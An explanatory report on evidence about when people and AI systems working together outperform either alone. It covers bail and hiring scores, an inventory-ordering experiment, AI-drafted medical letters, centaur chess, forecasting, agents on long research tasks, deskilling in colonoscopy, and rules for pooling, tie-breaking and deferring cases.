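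This result may conflict with that of Angelova and colleagues partly because the two studies define "the algorithm alone" differently. Angelova and colleagues moved the score's cutoff to match each judge's release rate, which tests only how well the score ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as issued. A score that ranked people well but recommended cash bail for too many of them would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

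The places, scores and judges also differed, and randomisation doesn't fully solve the selective labels problem. It allows a direct comparison of the judge with and without the assessment, but the algorithm never decided a defendant's case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its performance. Still, a court shouldn't assume that a score will beat its judges just because a different score beat judges elsewhere.

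### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hiring data, like bail data, are missing outcomes, since a firm never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, uses data from 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could ignore it, for instance by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available.

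After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer, which counts as augmentation. But managers who more often overruled the test made worse hires, according to Angelova and colleagues' summary of the study.

Hoffman and colleagues could partly check what would have happened otherwise, because firms sometimes later hired green applicants they had first passed over. These employees tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants managers had preferred. Managers might have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for better work, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of higher productivity.

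The results suggest that firms would do better if managers overruled the test less, but no firm hired by the test alone. The study compares managers who overrule the test often with those who do so less, and the two groups may differ in other ways. This comparison could also miss a skilled minority like the one Angelova and colleagues found among judges.

### Ordering stock with a formula and a language model

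Businesses have long let planners adjust a formula's output. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, cite a study by Fildes and colleagues of demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies. Planners' small adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate, while large ones tended to improve them. Planners probably make large changes only when they have a good reason, such as an upcoming promotion, whereas small changes may be little more than tinkering.

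Baek and colleagues tested a newer arrangement in a classroom experiment with 69 participants. Participants played an inventory game with up to three products, based on sales from the clothing retailer H&M. In each period they decided how much to order without knowing future demand or exactly when deliveries would arrive. They paid to hold unsold stock and lost sales when they ran out.

Every arrangement started with an ordering formula from operations research, the mathematical study of such decisions. The formula estimates demand from past sales, sets a target stock level, and orders enough to reach it, up to a cap. In some arrangements, a language model saw the formula's suggestion and could change it. The score is profit as a share of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand with no stock left over.

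| Arrangement | Who set the order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Formula | 0.376 |
| Formula and language model | Language model | 0.482 |
| Formula and person | Person | 0.466 |
| Formula, language model and person | Person | 0.534 |
| Formula and language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | Language model | 0.464 |

For each product, Baek and colleagues took the better score of two baselines, the person with the formula and the language model with the formula. These better scores averaged 0.484. People who saw both the formula's suggestion and the language model's advice scored 0.534, about 10% higher (p = 0.0001).

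This is good evidence that the person and the language model each added something to the other, but it doesn't quite show synergy as defined here, because nobody played without the formula. Unaided people might have done worse than 0.466, or better, since the formula scored only 0.376 by itself and may have misled some of them.

The AI baseline could have been stronger too. Baek and colleagues also tested the automated methods on 1,320 inventory problems. In one method, the language model forecasts demand and the formula then sets the order. On problems based on real sales with predictable delivery times, this method scored 0.537, compared with 0.525 for the AI baseline. It did much worse when delivery times were unpredictable. A company could choose between the two methods based on how predictable its suppliers' deliveries are, which might reduce the advantage of adding a person.

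#### What the people contributed

Baek and colleagues compared participants' orders with the language model's advice. For one product, some deliveries never arrived, but the formula still counted them as on the way, so it ordered too little. The language model only sometimes detected this. In the later periods, participants ordered much more than it advised. For a blazer, they ordered less than it advised in summer and more as autumn approached. They departed from its advice most after sudden jumps in demand.

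The language model improved on the formula in much the same ways, by noticing lost orders, seasons and shifts in demand. The person and the model were doing the same kind of reasoning rather than bringing opposite strengths. But they made partly different mistakes, which is enough for a gain if each can recognise when the other is right. A lost delivery is fairly easy to verify once someone points it out, which may be why participants could improve on the model's advice here when so many people in other experiments could not.

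These average patterns don't show how often an individual override was right. Participants who could only guide the language model every four periods scored slightly below the model alone, so people's knowledge helped only when they set the orders themselves.

#### Did individuals gain?

An average gain doesn't prove that any individual beat both the AI and their own unaided score. Suppose half of a group would score 0.4 alone, the other half 0.6, and the AI 0.5. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the group averages 0.55. That is higher than the 0.5 that the AI and the unaided group would each score, but each person has only matched the better of their own unaided score and the AI's.

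Baek and colleagues therefore estimated the average gain over whichever was better for each person, their own play with the formula or the AI. The gain was clear for one product (0.048, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.091). For the other two it was −0.012 and 0.022, neither distinguishable from zero. Most of the headline gain could thus come from people choosing sensibly between their own judgement and the AI's, which is still useful to a company, rather than from finding better orders than either would have placed.

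They also estimated the smallest share of people who must have gained. No participant played the same product both ways, so they compared two groups. Let a be the better of a person's own score and the AI's, and b their score when working with the AI. Then

P(b > a) ≥ the largest value of F_a(t) − F_b(t) over all scores t,

where F_a(t) and F_b(t) are the shares of people with a and b no higher than t. If 80% of people have an a of at most 0.5 but only 40% have a b that low, then at least 40% of people must have gained.

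The estimates for the three products were 60%, 30% and 36%. They are probably too high, because each group had only about 20 people, and the largest gap between two small samples is usually above zero even when the groups don't really differ. For the product with an average change of −0.012, a gain for 30% of people would mean that others lost by using the AI.

### Letters about dying patients

The pooled experiments gave only limited evidence that joint systems do better on creation tasks than on decisions. Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) ran a newer three-arm study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*. They wrote three scenarios about intensive care patients, each with five questions from the patient or family. Intensive care specialists answered the questions in one arm, GPT-5 answered them from a single prompt in another,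 and different specialists revised GPT-5 drafts from the same prompt in the third.

Fifteen doctors, fifteen nurses and fifteen people from outside healthcare rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. The table gives the estimated share of ratings that were 4 or 5.

| Rating | Physician | AI | Physician revising an AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical validity, rated by doctors and nurses | 65% | 53% | 85% |
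| Empathy, rated by doctors and nurses | 43% | 42% | 85% |
| Empathy, rated by others | 30% | 36% | 76% |

The revised drafts beat both alternatives on every measure. Physicians and GPT-5 also performed about equally well alone, as radiologists and AI do in breast screening.

The percentages exaggerate the difference in medical validity. Median scores were 4.0 for revised drafts, 3.7 for physicians and 3.5 for GPT-5, so close to the cutoff of 4 that a small shift moved many ratings across it. The gain in empathy was much larger, at 1.1 points over physicians alone.

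The raters also disagreed a great deal about medical validity. Differences between the texts accounted for only about 12% of the variation in their ratings. None of the raters was a certified intensive care specialist, so they may have missed errors a specialist would have caught.

A more serious problem is that different physicians wrote the two sets of answers. Only seven specialists took part, and one just entered the prompts, so apparently three physicians wrote each set. The analysis doesn't account for differences between writers, so one or two unusually warm writers among those revising drafts could explain much of the gain in empathy.

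The revised answers also went through two rounds of work. Kokita and colleagues had no condition in which one physician revised another's draft, so they can't tell whether GPT-5 helped or any first draft would have had the same effect. They didn't record how long the revisions took.

### Advertisements made with an AI partner

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, ran a much larger experiment on creative work. They assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank, either with another person or with an AI agent based on GPT-4o. The experiment compares AI partners with human ones, but it can't show synergy because it had no AI-alone condition and, as Ju and Aral acknowledge, no human-alone condition.

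The agent could chat, write text, and choose or generate images in the shared workspace. People with an AI partner produced 50% more ads per person than people paired with each other, although each human pair produced more in total. Independent raters scored the text of the human-AI ads 0.33 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of the human-human ads, and the images 0.13 points lower. The raters were about equally likely to say they would click on either kind of ad.

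Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. Ju and Aral attribute this to better text and worse images cancelling out. Ads with higher-rated text got slightly more clicks, while ads with higher-rated images cost less per click.

The human-AI ads were also more alike. Rating ads one by one doesn't reveal this, but it could matter to a business that wants to test many different ideas. People who left more of the writing to the agent tended to produce better-rated text and more similar ads. Ju and Aral didn't randomise how much people delegated, so other differences between these people could explain the pattern.

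### Do ratings exaggerate the gains?

Creative work usually has no right answer to check against, so researchers ask people to rate it. A bias shared by the raters could explain the apparent synergy. If they like polished or thorough writing whether or not it helps the reader, work that has been through two rounds of writing will have an advantage. In the trial of doctors' treatment decisions with GPT-4, for example, longer answers earned more marks. Length did not explain the ratings in Kokita and colleagues' study, but other features of style still could. Random disagreement between raters can't easily explain the synergy, because it adds noise to every condition and makes real differences harder to detect.

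In the advertising experiment, each additional point in an ad's text rating was associated with an increase of 0.007 percentage points in the share of viewers who clicked, which was about 0.15% overall. The human-AI teams' advantage of 0.33 points would therefore correspond to roughly 1.5% more clicks. Raters noticed a clear improvement in the writing, but it made very little difference to what readers did. Ratings may predict results better for other kinds of writing, since few people read advertisements closely.

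Ratings don't always favour joint work, though. In the experiment by Lai and colleagues, which is part of the pooled evidence, readers rated people's own summaries above AI drafts that people had edited. The inventory experiment found a gain in profit from joint work, and profit doesn't depend on taste.

Written work may also suit collaboration because a writer can combine the AI's ideas with their own, while a radiologist who disagrees with an AI about a scan has to choose between the two readings. For example, a doctor revising a letter can keep the AI's clear account of the treatment and address the family's particular fears. To measure this benefit separately from raters' preferences, researchers could have doctors revise drafts by either GPT-5 or a colleague, then test what families understood from each letter.

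## Does the human contribution disappear as AI improves?

In chess, the human contribution has almost disappeared. Teams of people and chess programs did better than programs alone between 2005 and 2008 and probably still had a small advantage in 2014. By 2017, some of the players thought the difference was negligible. In forecasting, studies from 2024 and 2025 found that people still added something to AI forecasts. AI agents working on long research tasks also still often need human help.

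### Three ways a contribution can shrink

A person's help can become less valuable for three reasons:

- The AI gets better. It makes fewer errors, so the person has less to correct.
- The AI's errors become a subset of the person's. Whenever the AI is wrong, the person is wrong too, so the person can't correct anything even if the AI still makes many errors.
- The person loses practice. The AI stays the same, but the person gets worse at working without it.

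The table shows what each change would do to the earlier example of an 80% accurate person and a 90% accurate AI with independent errors.

| | Human alone | AI alone | Cases where only the person is right | Best possible joint system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 90% | 8% | 98% |
| The AI gets better | 80% | 97% | 2.4% | 99.4% |
| The AI's errors become a subset of the person's | 80% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
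| The person loses practice | 70% | 90% | 7% | 97% |

The last column assumes that the person always knows when to overrule the AI, which people rarely do.

Researchers could tell these changes apart by testing the unaided person and the AI on the same cases every year or so. A fall in the person's own score would suggest lost practice. If that score holds steady, researchers could check how often the unaided person is right on the cases the AI gets wrong. In the table, that rate stays at 80% when the AI simply gets better, but falls to zero when the AI errs only on cases the person also gets wrong.

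Lost practice would be the hardest of the three to notice in ordinary work. In the table, the person's own accuracy falls by 10 points, but the best possible joint accuracy falls by only one point. An organisation that tracks only joint results might not discover the problem until the AI is unavailable.

### Chess teams from 2005 to 2014

Chess has the longest record of people and AI working together. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which he and his opponent could each consult a chess program, or *engine*. Freestyle tournaments later let entrants use any combination of people and engines. Players call a human-engine team a "centaur".

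The best-known freestyle chess series consisted of eight online events between 2005 and 2008. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) states that a human-computer team consistently finished first, although engines were already stronger than any human. That claim may be slightly too strong, because the winner of the second event used a chess computer called Hydra and may have let it play largely by itself.

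A tournament victory can depend on a few games, so move quality is better evidence. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan (2013) used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 performances from the freestyle events and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often the moves matched Stockfish's first choice, but slightly less than half when they were ranked by average error size.

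The engines' strong results on the second measure came from one series of test matches, in which they had two hours for the first 40 moves and more time after that. Freestyle players had less time, ranging from 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move to 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move for the whole game. The error figures may therefore understate how well the freestyle players did.

By 2014 the advantage was small. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) reports on a tournament he directed, in which 30 invited players could choose before each round whether to play as a team or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, teams had played engines 96 times. A draw counted as half a win.

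| | Games | Team wins | Draws | Engine wins | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team had White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Team had Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| All games | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The teams played White more often, which is an advantage because White moves first. Giving both colours equal weight lowers the teams' score to about 54%. With so few games, the margin of error is roughly 6 points either way, so the two sides may have been equally strong.

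The teams' lead also depended on which engine they faced. In the 30 games against a private engine running on unusually powerful computers, each side won four and 22 were drawn. The teams gained their whole lead in the other 66 games. Nickel notes that teams could use several computers at once, so some of their advantage may have come from extra computing power.

### What people added, and what it cost them

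Few of the useful human contributions on Nickel's list involve analyzing positions better than an engine. People decided which lines to analyze more deeply, how much time to spend on them, and which engine to trust when two gave different results. They also chose openings that suited a particular opponent.

In one chess game, several engines rated a winning queen move as a draw. The player trusted them and chose another move. His opponent saw how strong the queen move was because he was analysing it with another engine, Komodo. In later tests, one leading engine took well over an hour to rank the winning move first, while another took three minutes. A person comparing engines could therefore catch an error that one of them would have made alone.

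People also slowed their teams down because they had to operate the software and sometimes entered or read something wrongly. An engine playing alone avoided these delays and could keep analyzing throughout its opponent's thinking time.

These contributions require different skills from ordinary chess. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same people's results in ordinary, team and engine-only tournaments, the last of which still have people choosing and tuning the engines. Once engines were involved, skill at working with them predicted success and skill at ordinary chess no longer did. The two skills were unrelated or even negatively related.

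This shows which people did well, but it doesn't show that a team with a skilled operator still beats the best engine. Skill at choosing engines can also become obsolete. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), choosing between engines with different styles is useful again, but a program now makes the choice.

### When did the advantage end?

A common claim is that engines alone had overtaken the best human-engine teams by 2017. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) repeats it as a warning for doctors. The date matches that of an online tournament with $20,000 in prizes, in which an engine reportedly came first and the best team third.

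One tournament can't establish this. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion about the event, one competitor thought that teams still played better than engines, but by so little that the choice had become "more a question of style than one of strength". Another said that most wins came from mistakes in prepared openings or from games against weak entrants, and warned that mouse slips and lost connections could decide the results because so many games were drawn.

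The evidence therefore supports a gradual decline in the human contribution, to almost nothing by about 2017, better than a takeover by engines in a single year. None of these tournaments was a controlled comparison, because entrants chose their own computers and whether to play as a team.

Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulation suggests how the advantage could fade while the weaker player still has something to add. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateurs, with Leela, an engine that learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" program chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against another engine. These are the results when Maia and Leela were about equally strong:

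| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia and Leela, with a strong engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Maia and Leela, with a manager trained on this pair's results | 0.54 |
| Maia and Leela, with a manager that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The strong engine would have scored 0.94 alone at its best setting. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it made a poor manager because it chose moves that would work if it played the rest of the game, and its weaker teammates couldn't follow them up. The trained manager had never been taught chess but had learned when each teammate tended to do better.

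The researchers then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with stronger versions. Against the two strongest, neither realistic manager picked out enough of Maia's good moves to outperform Leela playing alone, but the manager that could simulate the game still did. Maia still sometimes chose a better move than Leela, but these cases were rare and hard to recognise. The simulation probably exaggerates how much Maia could have added, because that manager also knew how the opponent would reply.

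Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, call a person in this position an "asymmetric error channel", because there are many chances to spoil a good move and few to improve one. They argue that people can still add value in other ways, such as setting objectives or choosing tools. But of the 84 groups of chess studies published since 2023 in their review, only seven measured whether people and AI did better together, and none of those tested a language model.

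### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days rather than minutes for each move, and their international federation does not forbid engines. This removes the main drawback of involving a person. A player with nothing to add can play the engine's move, so a team should do worse than its engine alone only if the person makes a slip or overrules the engine badly.

People can still do a few useful things with the extra time. A correspondence player in the forum discussion said he had beaten engines in the 2017 tournament by preparing his own openings and comparing several engines. When the engines rated multiple moves about equally, he picked one he thought could lead to an attack. But he said winning there was becoming harder, and that correspondence chess had the same problem with draws.

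Chess is probably a draw if both sides play perfectly, and good engines with enough time now come close to perfect play. If 98 of 100 games are drawn, a team that wins the other two scores only 51%. The person may still be choosing more promising moves, but this would be hard to detect in the results. In this sense, the human contribution disappears because the opponent makes almost no errors to exploit. In most other work, performance is further from perfect.

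### Do people still improve AI forecasts?

Even a perfect forecaster can't be certain about most future events, so forecasting has no equivalent of the perfectly played draw. Researchers usually score forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

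Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that searched the news and estimated probabilities for questions from forecasting sites. The system scored 0.179 and the combined forecasts of the sites' users scored 0.149, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two, with four-fifths of the weight on the users, scored 0.146. This is synergy, but it improved on the users' score by only about 2%.

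The Brier score is a mean squared error, so the formula for averaging two estimates applies. These three scores imply a correlation of roughly 0.83 between the users' errors and the AI's. If that correlation and the users' accuracy stayed the same while the AI improved, the best weight on the users' estimates would shrink steadily until the AI scored about 0.10, when including them would stop helping. The correlation would probably change too, so this is only a rough guide.

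How the forecasts are combined also matters. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of 31 events by 12 language models and 925 people. The models' median forecast scored 0.20 and the people's 0.19, not a significant difference. Two of the models became 17% to 28% more accurate when they were shown the human median and allowed to revise their forecasts, but a simple average of the human and AI forecasts did better still. Language models, like radiologists, don't necessarily give someone else's opinion the right weight.

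According to a 2025 technical report, AIA Forecaster, an AI system from the investment firm Bridgewater, matched expert human forecasters on a standard set of questions. On a harder set, it was less accurate than prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Combining the system's forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using the market price alone. Some traders may use AI, so the market price may not be a purely human forecast.

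In all three studies, the human and AI forecasts contained somewhat different information. But the studies used models that are now well behind the best ones, so these results can't show whether people would still improve the best AI forecasts of 2026.

### Why long tasks need more human help

OpenAI said in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks its agents completed successfully had still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. These agents are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, such as writing code, running it and interpreting the results.

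This figure comes from OpenAI's own measurements and covers only tasks that succeeded. It also doesn't show that the people were better than the agents at the work, since an agent might only have needed someone to clarify the goal or point out that it had gone off course.

Such small interventions can be very valuable because errors build up over a long task. Suppose an agent completes eight-hour tasks half the time, with the same risk of failure in every hour. It has an 84% chance of getting through any two-hour stretch. If a person checks the work every two hours, notices every failure and lets the agent retry the failed stretch once, the chance of completing the whole task rises to about 90%. The person does none of the research, and an agent that could reliably notice its own failures would get the same benefit without a person.

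Single judgements offer no such opportunity, whereas someone supervising a long task can often wait for evidence, such as a program that crashes.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes two results that fit this explanation. In a simulated vending business, every model tested had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop of failures and never recovered. On AI research problems, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

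Both results are from 2025 or earlier, and the second almost certainly understates what agents can do now. Margondai and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. The task length at which people overtake agents has therefore probably increased.

Besides avoiding a build-up of errors, open-ended research requires someone to decide what would count as a good answer. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, gave a similar outcome.

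Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents succeed, and authors may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. Still, the outcome suggests that engineering and producing acceptable research are separate abilities. The study didn't test whether the projects would have succeeded with a researcher guiding the agents, so it shows a weakness of AI alone, not a benefit of collaboration.

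### Do people lose their skills?

The most discussed evidence of lost practice comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help spot growths. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies (Harvey, 2025, *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*). The study's main comparison was between colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it, 1,443 in total.

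| | Procedures in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 25.3% |

The detection rate for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, fell by 6 percentage points. Harvey describes this as a 6% decline in cancer detection, but the relative decline was about a fifth, and adenomas are not yet cancers.

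The study measured doctors' unaided performance before and after they started using AI, which is the right way to detect lost practice. But it was observational, so other changes could have caused the fall. Margondai and colleagues list several objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. The study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become less skilled. Harvey adds that the centres were doing more procedures, so the doctors may have been tired.

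The detection rate in procedures with AI is another reason for caution because, at 25.3%, it was lower than the rate before the centres had any AI. Lost skill could explain this if the AI made up for only about half of the loss. But different patients or a heavier workload would also lower detection both with and without AI, even if the doctors were as skilled as before.

Other technologies have had mixed effects on people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite research finding that pilots' manual flying skills survived long use of automation much better than their ability to track the situation and diagnose faults. Those are the skills a person needs when the automation fails. By contrast, reviews covering well over a hundred classroom studies found that calculators improved students' skills.

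People can also learn from an AI that is better than they are. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment by Schut and colleagues (2025), who extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program stronger than any human, and taught them to four elite grandmasters. The grandmasters did better after the lessons. With only four players, the experiment shows that such learning is possible but not that it is common. The grandmasters were also deliberately studying the program's ideas, whereas a doctor who follows an AI's markings during a busy clinic may have little chance to learn from them.

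A randomised trial could separate lost skill from changes in patients and workload. Half the doctors would use the AI for several months while the other half worked without it. All would then look for growths in the same recorded colonoscopies without the AI. Recordings can't test how well a doctor handles the camera, but they would show whether doctors who had used the AI had become worse at spotting growths on the screen.

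## Which ways of dividing the work beat either party?

In most of the experiments so far, a person saw the AI's answer and decided what to do with it. Other designs take away some of that choice by having a formula combine the two answers, a second person settle disagreements, or a rule send each case to one party. The clearest synergy comes from formulas that pool answers given separately. Most of this evidence comes from recombining recorded answers on a computer, so we know more about what these designs could achieve than about how people would work under them.

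### Pooling doctors' and models' diagnoses

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested pooling in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They took 2,133 written cases, and 40,762 answers doctors had already given, from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and trainees practise diagnosis. They then gave the cases to five language models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2, Mistral Large and GPT-4) and asked each to rank its five most likely diagnoses.

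Software first matched every answer to a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for a disease counted as the same answer. A formula then gave each diagnosis a score:

score = Σ w_j / r_j

Here r_j is the diagnosis's rank on member j's list, and w_j is that member's weight. A first choice earns the member's full weight, a second choice earns half, and a third choice earns one third. The pooled list ranks the diagnoses by score.

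Suppose a doctor with a weight of 1 ranks a blood clot first and pneumonia second. A model with a weight of 1.2 lists heart failure, pneumonia and a blood clot, in that order. The clot scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, heart failure 1.2 and pneumonia 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The doctor's first choice wins, although the model has more weight, because the model also listed it. In larger groups, a diagnosis that no member ranks first can win if enough members rank it second.

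The weights come from past cases. Each member starts at 1 and, for every case they get right, gains weight equal to the share of the group that got it wrong, so they gain most by being right when the others are wrong. Zöller and colleagues learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Most doctors had answered too few cases to get their own weight, so all doctors shared one.

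One doctor pooled with one model did better than either alone. Adding more doctors improved the results further. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, generally helped a little. A group of doctors gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another doctor.

#### Why a weaker doctor still helped

Four of the five models outperformed the average doctor, but adding a doctor still improved them because doctors and models missed different diagnoses. The best model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and an individual doctor left it off in 49%. But in about 30% of the cases the model missed, the doctor had listed the right diagnosis.

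Someone who could always pick the better of the doctor's and the model's lists would have had the right diagnosis in 76% of cases, compared with 66% for the model alone. Both therefore missed it in about 24% of cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed it in 17%, so the error correlation was roughly 0.3. Doctors could submit a single diagnosis while the models always gave five, so this measure probably understates how well the doctors did.

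Pooling can only use this difference if it works without anyone knowing in advance who is right. Open-ended diagnosis makes that easier because there is usually one right answer and thousands of wrong ones, so correct answers match more often than wrong ones do. When doctors and models were both wrong, they rarely gave the same wrong diagnosis. Models shared mistakes with each other much more often.

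In a yes-or-no task, two parties who are both wrong always give the same answer, which limits how much pooling their answers can help. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people without AI were right 67.8% of the time, and majority votes among them raised this to 70.5%. Three people with independent errors would have reached 75.6%, so shared errors removed about two-thirds of the possible gain.

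#### What the simulation leaves out

Zöller and colleagues assembled their groups afterwards from doctors who had answered the same case. The groups never met, and no doctor saw a model's list. The study shows that combining separate answers with a formula can do better than either party alone. A doctor who received the pooled list as advice might still reject it, and Zöller and colleagues suggest testing this next.

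The cases also went through an editorial board, which may have favoured interesting ones over the simple complaints common in a normal clinic. Zöller and colleagues therefore think their gains are an upper bound on what clinics could expect. The models are at least two years old, and adding doctors helped the best model least, so we can't assume that one doctor would still improve the best models of 2026.

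Pooling the diagnoses of several doctors might beat a single AI model. The pooled list of five doctors contained the right diagnosis in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for the best single model. Most trials compare an AI with one doctor at a time, so they understate how well a hospital could do by combining its doctors' diagnoses.

### Giving the doctors' answers to the model

In *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance in solving complex clinical cases*, Lam and colleagues (2025) used language models to combine human and AI judgments. They gave 35 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital to five models and to doctors in training. The researchers then gave the models the cases again, with a pooled list of the doctors' diagnoses.

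With the pooled list, the models more often included the right diagnosis and ranked it first. A single doctor's list helped less reliably and sometimes made a model worse. Pooling probably helped because it filtered out individual doctors' mistakes before the model saw them. The doctors also improved after seeing the list from OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the five models.

Having people advise and the AI decide reverses the usual roles. This avoids the problem of doctors rejecting good advice, but models can also misjudge how much weight to give people's opinions, as Schoenegger and colleagues found in forecasting. They can also repeat those opinions, as GPT-4 often did in Everett and colleagues' trial.

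The test was also small, with thirty-five cases. Giving a model the pooled lists of several other models instead of the doctors' lists would show whether it gained from the doctors' knowledge or from any second set of suggestions.

### A second person breaks the tie

Pooling with learned weights needs past results, but Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a simpler rule that doesn't. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen either answer, decides. The researchers call this a hybrid confirmation tree. It amounts to a majority vote of two people and an AI, with the second person consulted only when needed.

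If people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all errors are independent, the accuracy of this rule is

J = h² + 2ah(1 − h).

J is higher than h whenever the AI does better than a coin flip. It is higher than a whenever

a/(1 − a) < (h/(1 − h))².

The rule beats the AI alone when the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of one person's odds. If each person is right 75% of the time, their odds are 3 to 1, so the rule beats any AI with odds below 9 to 1, or 90% accuracy. This condition is lenient, which shows how much independent judgments help. Two people who are each right 80% of the time would raise accuracy from the AI's 90% to 92.8% without anyone having to spot the AI's errors.

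Berger and colleagues tested the rule on ten earlier datasets covering skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, fake reviews, news headlines and rearrest. They used more than 41,000 judgements to calculate what would have happened for every possible pair of people. The rule beat showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

They also report how each design resolved disagreements. The first person was wrong and the AI right in 21% of cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. The last column of the table is a rough estimate from these rounded averages and assumes that people never changed an answer the AI agreed with.

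| Who decides | Right when only the AI was right at first | Right when only the person was right at first | Estimated overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0% | 100% | 69% |
| Person who sees the AI's advice | 34% | 80% | 74% |
| Second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% | 77% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 77% |

The tie-break rule recovers what people lose by rejecting good advice, but on average it only matches the AI. If errors had been independent, the formula would have predicted about 81%. The gap comes mostly from cases where the AI was wrong and the first person was right (the second column of figures). In those cases, the second person sided with the AI more than half the time, presumably because the same features misled the second person and the AI.

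Results varied around the average. The tie-break rule raised accuracy further where people with advice had already done better than the AI alone, which is synergy, but only narrowed the gap to the AI where they had done worse. The rule also depends on people being able to do the task. On hotel reviews, unaided people were right only 51% of the time, and three of the designs that showed people an explanation beat the tie-break rule.

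The rule needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so a fairer comparison would give the advice design a second person equally often. Berger and colleagues suggest keeping senior staff for the tie-breaks. They estimate that the least accurate third of people would score 17 points higher with a tie-breaker from the top third than with AI advice. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers seem to have chosen the top third using the same unaided answers that then broke the ties, so lucky guesses count twice.

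In a real clinic, the second person would also have to stay unaware of the first two answers. In the Stockholm breast-screening trial, radiologists who knew that only the AI had flagged a scan seem to have become reluctant to recall the woman.

### Sending each case to one party

Deferral avoids combining answers altogether by giving each case to whichever party is likelier to get it right. The joint system's lead over the AI is then easy to calculate:

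J − A = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on them).

When people and an AI divide the cases, the team's lead over people alone comes from the cases the AI keeps, and its lead over the AI alone comes from the cases people get. To beat both, the team therefore needs only for each party to do better than the other on the cases it handles.

Suppose that 80 of 100 cases are routine and 20 are unusual. Working alone, the AI is right on 95% of the routine cases and 55% of the unusual ones, or 87% overall. People working alone are right on 80% of both kinds.

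| Routing | Routine cases sent to people | Unusual cases sent to people | Joint system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| 10% errors | 10% | 90% | 90.3% |
| 30% errors | 30% | 70% | 86.9% |
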